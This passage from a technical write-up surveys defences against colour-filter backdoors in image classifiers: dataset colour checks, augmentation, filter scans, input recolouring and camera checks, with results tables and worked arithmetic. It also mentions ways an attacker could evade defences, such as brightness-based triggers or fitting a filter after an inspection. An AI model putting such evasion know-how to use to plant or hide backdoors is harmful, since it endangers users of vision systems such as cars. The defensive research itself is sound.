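The results for STRIP, spectral signatures and fine-pruning are less certain, because *Color Backdoor* reports them mainly as plots and tests each defence in only one or two configurations. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who adapt to them, and attacks should also be tested against defenders who adapt. For colour triggers, a good start would be to run ABS, FeatureRE and UNICORN on models trained for real lenses, with and without the random tints that narrow the trigger.

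## Defences aimed at colour

A developer can look for a colour trigger in the training data, during training, in the finished model, in each incoming image and at the camera. Researchers have tried only some of these defences on backdoored models, and always with edited images instead of photos taken through a real coloured lens.

| Stage | Defence | Tested on colour or filter backdoors? |
|---|---|---|
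| Training data | Look for a colour cast shared by images with one label | No |
| Training | Change colours at random | Yes, with little effect |
| Model | Apply many filters and watch the predictions | Yes, with five known photo filters |
| Input | Shift colours at random | Yes, with some effect at a high cost |
| Input | Reduce the number of colour levels | Yes, with almost no effect |
| Input | Convert to greyscale, then recolour | Yes, with a strong effect |
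| Camera | White balance, reference patch, second camera, inspection | No |

### Looking for a shared cast in the training data

The poisoned samples in a colour attack share a tint and a label, so a developer can look for them by calculating the average colour of every image and comparing the results across labels. This takes minutes and needs no trained model. However, only arithmetic suggests that it would work, because the papers on colour attacks report no test of it.

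The CIFAR-10 attack puts about 2,500 tinted images under the same label as 5,000 genuine ones. The earlier orange shift of 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 raises the difference between red and blue by 0.10 in each tinted image. A third of the images under the label are tinted, so the label's average difference rises by 0.033. If the difference varies between genuine images with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average of 100 trusted images from the same class would be accurate to about 0.008, and a gap of 0.033 would stand out. The trusted images need to come from the same class because classes differ in colour anyway. Ship images, for example, usually contain a lot of blue.

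Finding the individual poisoned images is harder. If the developer removes every image whose colour is closer to the tinted average than to the genuine average, this discards 73% of the tinted images and 27% of the genuine ones. About 665 poisoned images remain, or 1.4% of the reduced training set. *Color Backdoor* reports no results for poisoning rates below 3%, so it is unclear whether so few would still implant the backdoor. The developer could instead check every image with the suspect label by hand.

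A simulated shift also turns black pixels into a dark version of the tint, so the darkest pixels of the poisoned images would match one another more closely than the images' average colours do. A check for this match would miss photographs taken through real glass, which leaves black unchanged.

### Changing colours during training

Many developers already randomly alter the colours of training images so that a network learns to cope with different lighting. Jiang and colleagues tested this as a defence in *Color Backdoor*, changing hue and saturation by up to 30%. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) under this defence with the undefended results given earlier.

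| Colour space of the trigger | CIFAR-10, before → after | CIFAR-100, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RGB | 90.32 → 86.01 | 92.83 → 84.75 |
| HSV | 94.26 → 81.62 | 93.15 → 80.43 |
| LAB | 97.44 → 93.10 | 96.74 → 85.26 |
| YCbCr | 93.50 → 87.89 | 82.95 → 85.94 |
| XYZ | 99.16 → 96.80 | 97.84 → 90.17 |
| LUV | 97.55 → 91.09 | 96.27 → 88.32 |

The attack's success rate stayed between 80.43% and 96.80%, and in one case it rose. Clean accuracy was 87.15% to 89.81% on CIFAR-10 and 63.79% to 65.44% on CIFAR-100. Models with neither the attack nor the defence reached 90.05% and 66.86%.

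The journal version of *Color Backdoor* adds tests of the LUV trigger against two other kinds of augmentation. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, left the ASR at 96.75% on CIFAR-10 and 95.04% on CIFAR-100. StyleMix, which also mixes the styles of images, left it at 91.87% and 89.96%.

Jiang and colleagues say the failure occurs because clean and triggered images have "extremely different color styles" and still form two separate groups after the random changes. This explanation fits poorly with their description of the tint as imperceptible, although a network can separate groups of images that a person cannot.

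The arithmetic of hue changes gives a more specific reason. In common software, a hue change of 30% means a rotation of up to 108 degrees in either direction around the colour circle, which turns an orange tint into anything from violet to green. (*Color Backdoor* does not define the percentage.) Averaged over all these rotations, the part of the tint that still points towards orange is

sin(108°) / 1.885 = 0.50

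where 1.885 is 108 degrees in radians. Half the tint therefore still predicts the target class. Changes of hue and saturation also leave the brightest of a pixel's three values alone, so a network can learn any brightening that comes with the tint. The HSV trigger lost the most on both datasets, nearly 13 percentage points, perhaps because hue and saturation are two of its three components.

If this is right, a different augmentation should work better. Suppose the trigger adds 0.12 to the red channel, 5% of the images are poisoned, and the developer adds a random amount of red between −0.10 and 0.10 to every training image. No clean image gains 0.12, so every image with that much extra red has the false label. If the developer widens the range to ±0.15, some clean images also gain 0.12 and outnumber the poisoned ones there by 19 to 1, so the network reduces its loss by giving the true label.

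The traffic-sign attack indirectly supports training with wide random colour shifts as a defence. The attackers included randomly tinted images with correct labels, and these stopped most other colours from triggering the backdoor. But Jiang and colleagues do not report trying training with wide random shifts, which would be an easy and useful experiment.

The random changes should look like those a camera produces if they are to defend against a real filter. Afifi and Brown found that ordinary colour augmentation imitates white-balance errors poorly, so they built a more realistic version. Their program uses a collection of 1,797 photographs, each stored with wrongly balanced versions of itself. For each new image, it finds photographs in the collection with similar colours and applies a blend of their known colour errors. The errors cover lighting from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, or from orange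 to blue, so green and magenta filters fall outside the range. Afifi and Brown developed the method for miscoloured photographs and did not test it on backdoors.

The results in the table also vary by colour, so testing a defence on only one can be misleading. Herath and colleagues found a similar spread with coloured objects in federated learning, where the server used MultiKrum, a rule that rejects updates too far from those of other participants. With blond hair as the target class, white masks succeeded 86.10% of the time and black masks 71.80%, so a test with black masks alone would have understated the threat by about 14 percentage points.

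### Testing a finished model with many filters

A developer who receives a finished model can apply simulated filters to clean images and check whether the predictions cluster in one class. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* does this with five photo filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. The program runs each filtered image through the model, ignores predictions with low confidence and counts how often the label changes. The program flags the model if the count passes a limit.

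The method needs only the model's predictions and some clean images from each class. On models from the third TrojAI round, its AUC for filter backdoors was 0.933, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 93.3% of the time. A full scan, including a separate search for patches, took roughly 20 to 50 minutes per model.

That score depends on knowing the attackers' five filters in advance. The algorithm as printed also counts every changed label, whichever class the image moves to, so a filter that merely makes a model less accurate raises the count. This may have caused some of the false alarms, which the researchers attribute to "natural" backdoors in clean models.

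An invented example shows why it matters which label a filter shifts predictions to. A developer has 20 pictures of each of five kinds of road sign and counts the labels a model gives them with each of three simulated filters applied.

| Filter | Stop | Give way | Speed limit | No entry | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Green | 18 | 23 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Blue | 14 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 46 |
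| Orange | 3 | 2 | 91 | 2 | 2 |

With the orange filter, the model classifies 71 of the 80 other signs (89%) as "speed limit", which strongly suggests a backdoor. With the blue filter, it classifies 26 of 80 (33%) as "roundabout", but roundabout signs are blue, so a clean model might do the same. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes how models learn such shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Running the same filters on a model the developer has trained on trusted data would help distinguish a backdoor from a learned shortcut.

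This test can miss a backdoor that affects only one kind of sign, which is what the attackers wanted in the traffic-sign paper. If the orange filter made the classifier label all 20 stop signs as speed limits and changed nothing else, only 25% of the signs outside the speed-limit class would change label, fewer than with the harmless blue filter. The developer therefore has to check each pair of classes. In that check, 100% of the stop signs would move to the speed-limit class, whereas the blue filter moved at most 40% of any class.

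Testing random tints can also miss a backdoor that responds to only a narrow range of colours. After Jiang and colleagues trained their lens backdoor to ignore other tints, random filters activated it either 0.07% or 7% of the time on GTSRB, depending on how their figure is read. A test of 100 random tints would almost certainly include one that works if the rate is 7%, but would have only about a 7% chance of doing so if the rate is 0.07%.

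A regular grid would be more reliable than random tints. With the tolerance estimated earlier for a rate of 0.07%, about 4,000 evenly spaced tints would cover every shift between 0 and 0.15 per channel. Testing 100 images per tint would take 400,000 predictions, a modest job for a graphics processor. A grid of uniform shifts could miss a photo filter that changes contrast or a piece of glass that darkens each channel in proportion. It would also miss a trigger that combines a tint with an object. TrojAI included a related trigger, a patch that works only in one colour.

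A developer with access to the weights can search for the filter instead of guessing it. *TOP* looks for an "adversarial filter" w that changes an image x to

x′ = x + w ∗ x

where ∗ slides a small grid of weights across the image. If the grid covers one pixel and treats the channels separately, each value becomes (1 + wₖ) times the original, which is a gain. The earlier orange filter multiplies the stored values by about 0.95, 0.79 and 0.66, so the search would have to find weights of −0.05, −0.21 and −0.34. Such a filter leaves black pixels black, as glass does, and so cannot reproduce a constant colour shift. Adding one constant per channel would cover both cases, though nobody has reported testing this on colour backdoors. *TOP* reports that adversarial filters significantly improved the detection of models with Instagram triggers.

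UNICORN, the more flexible search described earlier, also recovers filters well. Wang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that its recovered versions of three Instagram filters made the network classify 94.57% to 97.50% of test images as the target class.

### Shifting or coarsening the colours of incoming images

A developer who cannot find the backdoor can only alter the tint of each image before it reaches the classifier. Jiang and colleagues added a random shift of up to 0.1 in either direction to each colour component and repeated the experiment 50 times. The ASR fell sharply in some runs and stayed high in others. They found that the defence worked only when the shift pointed away from the trigger and cancelled it.

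Such large swings suggest that each run used one shift for the whole test set. If every image had its own random shift, the average over thousands of images would hardly change from run to run.

The journal version gives averages for three ranges, shown here as ASR / clean accuracy in per cent.

| Random shift | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.55 / 89.77 | 96.27 / 65.86 |
| Up to 0.10 | 81.79 / 83.14 | 75.09 / 56.09 |
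| Up to 0.15 | 78.54 / 77.64 | 69.30 / 53.15 |
| Up to 0.20 | 72.60 / 64.21 | 62.98 / 48.05 |

The printed table reverses the two numbers in each defended pair, almost certainly by mistake. As printed, random shifts would raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.86% to 75.09%. The paper's text also says accuracy sometimes fell by more than the ASR, which is true of the backdoor results only if the columns are swapped back.

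The simplified rule from earlier, that a picture activates the backdoor if its tint is closer to the trigger than to no tint, gives similar results. For the orange shift, it predicts success rates of 86%, 75% and 69%. A random shift therefore cancels the tint in only a minority of cases, so a car that takes a majority vote over many frames would still usually misread the sign.

Earlier experiments with patches don't show how well random colour changes defend against a tint. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) changed the hue of test images by up to 0.4. The BadNets patch kept an ASR of 100%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 88.5%. But the patch was black and white, so changing the hue did not alter it.

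Reducing the colour depth (the number of bits used to store each channel) is even less effective against a tint. The journal version reports these results, again as ASR / clean accuracy.

| Bits per channel | Levels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 97.55 / 89.77 | 96.27 / 65.86 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.39 / 88.31 | 95.46 / 64.02 |
| 4 | 16 | 97.12 / 85.49 | 95.24 / 62.61 |
| 3 | 8 | 96.17 / 71.18 | 92.01 / 44.54 |
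| 2 | 4 | 95.30 / 38.64 | 87.74 / 21.37 |

Rounding removes detail but preserves averages fairly well. With four levels, neighbouring levels are 85 steps apart on the 8-bit scale. If the pixel values are evenly spread, raising the red values by 31 steps moves about 36% of the pixels up one level. The average then rises by 36% of 85, or about 31 steps, the same as without rounding.

### Converting to greyscale and recolouring

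The strongest defence tested replaces an image's original colours. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues converted each incoming image to greyscale and recoloured it with DDColor, a network that adds plausible colours. They also trained the classifier with colour augmentation so that it could cope with imperfect recolouring. The results, given as ASR / clean accuracy in per cent, depend on the images used to train DDColor.

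| Training images for DDColor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.55 / 89.77 | 96.27 / 65.86 |
| The attacker's poisoned dataset | 7.32 / 85.35 | 6.77 / 62.04 |
| The clean version of the dataset | 4.22 / 87.52 | 3.01 / 65.89 |
| A different clean dataset | 5.77 / 76.05 | 4.96 / 50.22 |

Training DDColor on the clean version of the dataset gives the best results, but a developer who had that version could train the classifier on it and avoid the backdoor. In practice the choice is between the poisoned dataset, which lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, and unrelated images, which lower it by 14 to 16. Recolouring with the poisoned dataset works surprisingly well, given that 5% of the pictures DDColor was trained on had the attacker's tint.

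Greyscale conversion does not remove the whole trigger. With the luminance weights given earlier, the orange shift still brightens the grey image by 0.07, or about 18 steps. This brightening evidently did not activate the backdoor often, perhaps because the classifier had learned to respond to a tint and because ordinary photographs vary much more in brightness. An attacker who expected the defence could choose a trigger that mainly changes brightness, although a real camera's automatic exposure would weaken it.

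*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack on untampered models that moves only the colour information in an image. It suggests that greyscale conversion could block the attack, but that an attacker could get round this by adding small changes in brightness.

The timing of colour removal also matters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier learned to recognise the tint from coloured training images, and the defence then removed it from incoming images. If the developer also removed the colour from the poisoned training images, the classifier could learn any remaining brightness difference, which incoming triggered images would share. The ASR might then be higher than in the table. *Color Backdoor* and its journal version do not report this experiment.

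### What a classifier loses without colour

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that networks trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 were less accurate on normal images than those trained in colour, and less robust to almost all the attacks tried, including one that works by changing colours. The attacks targeted models without backdoors, so the result is consistent with the success of recolouring against backdoors. It shows that colour helps a network even with cars, birds and other objects that people recognise by shape.

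The loss is greater when colour separates the classes. Jiang and colleagues note that traffic signs are mainly yellow, blue, red and black, and use these colours to find the sign in a picture. In the United States, a yellow diamond gives a permanent warning, and an orange one with the same symbol warns of roadworks. Some flowers also differ mainly in petal colour. If two equally common classes differ only in colour, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on them once colour is removed. If such pairs make up a tenth of the images, overall accuracy can fall by five percentage points.

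Recolouring cannot restore this information, because DDColor has to guess the colour from shape and brightness, and might colour every diamond yellow. The published tests cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so they do not measure the loss on road signs or flowers, which researchers have used to test colour triggers.

Every defence that alters colour risks losing colour information that helps the classifier recognise signs. Removing only the overall cast loses less, because a red sign stays redder than the road around it. But if a blue sign fills most of the picture, grey-world white balance will treat the sign's colour as a cast and turn it grey. A car should therefore estimate the correction from the whole camera frame before cropping to the sign.

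### Checking the camera

No published test combines a real lens with a defence. The lens results in the traffic-sign paper came from undefended models. The journal version adds a further test, also on undefended models, in which three lenses reached success rates of 96.27%, 98.65% and 98.06% with a single stop sign. The case for checks at the camera is therefore based on optics rather than experiments.

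White balance can remove much of a filter's tint, as the earlier derivation showed. Correcting a finished file is harder, because the camera has already applied other colour adjustments. Afifi and Brown found that one multiplier per channel was inadequate for such files, so they used an earlier method that estimates a high-degree polynomial correction for each image. Wrong white balance lowers the accuracy of standard networks on ImageNet by about ten percentage points, so the correction could be worthwhile even without an attacker. As with greyscale conversion, correcting only the incoming images may be safer, because a network trained on corrected poisoned samples could learn the traces the correction leaves.

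A small grey patch in the camera's view, perhaps on the bonnet of a car, gives the software a surface of known colour, so it can correct the picture without assuming that the scene averages out to grey. But the software cannot detect a filter from the patch alone, because an orange filter and orange light make the patch look the same to the camera. Lighting the patch with a lamp of known colour, under a hood that keeps out daylight, would let the software tell the two apart.

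A second camera also solves this problem, because both cameras receive roughly the same light. The table uses the earlier example of a grey wall, with the orange filter on only one camera.

| Light | Red divided by blue, clear camera | Red divided by blue, filtered camera | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sun | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Open shade | 0.62 | 1.38 | 2.23 |
| Evening | 1.71 | 3.86 | 2.26 |

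The values in the last column hardly change with the light, so a simple threshold could detect the filter. The software would need the values from before white balance, because white balance might correct each camera's picture separately and hide the difference. It would also have to compare areas that both cameras can see, since one may face the sunset while the other faces a shaded wall. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to put matching filters on both cameras.

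A car with only one camera could check for a filter by keeping a record of its white-balance settings. A filter would change them suddenly and the change would persist at every time of day, unlike the temporary change at sunset. A very pale filter might not stand out from normal variation.

The simplest check is for a mechanic to inspect the lens for added glass or film during a service and photograph a white card under a known lamp. This costs little and does not depend on how the backdoor works, but an attacker can fit the filter after the inspection or remove it before the next one.
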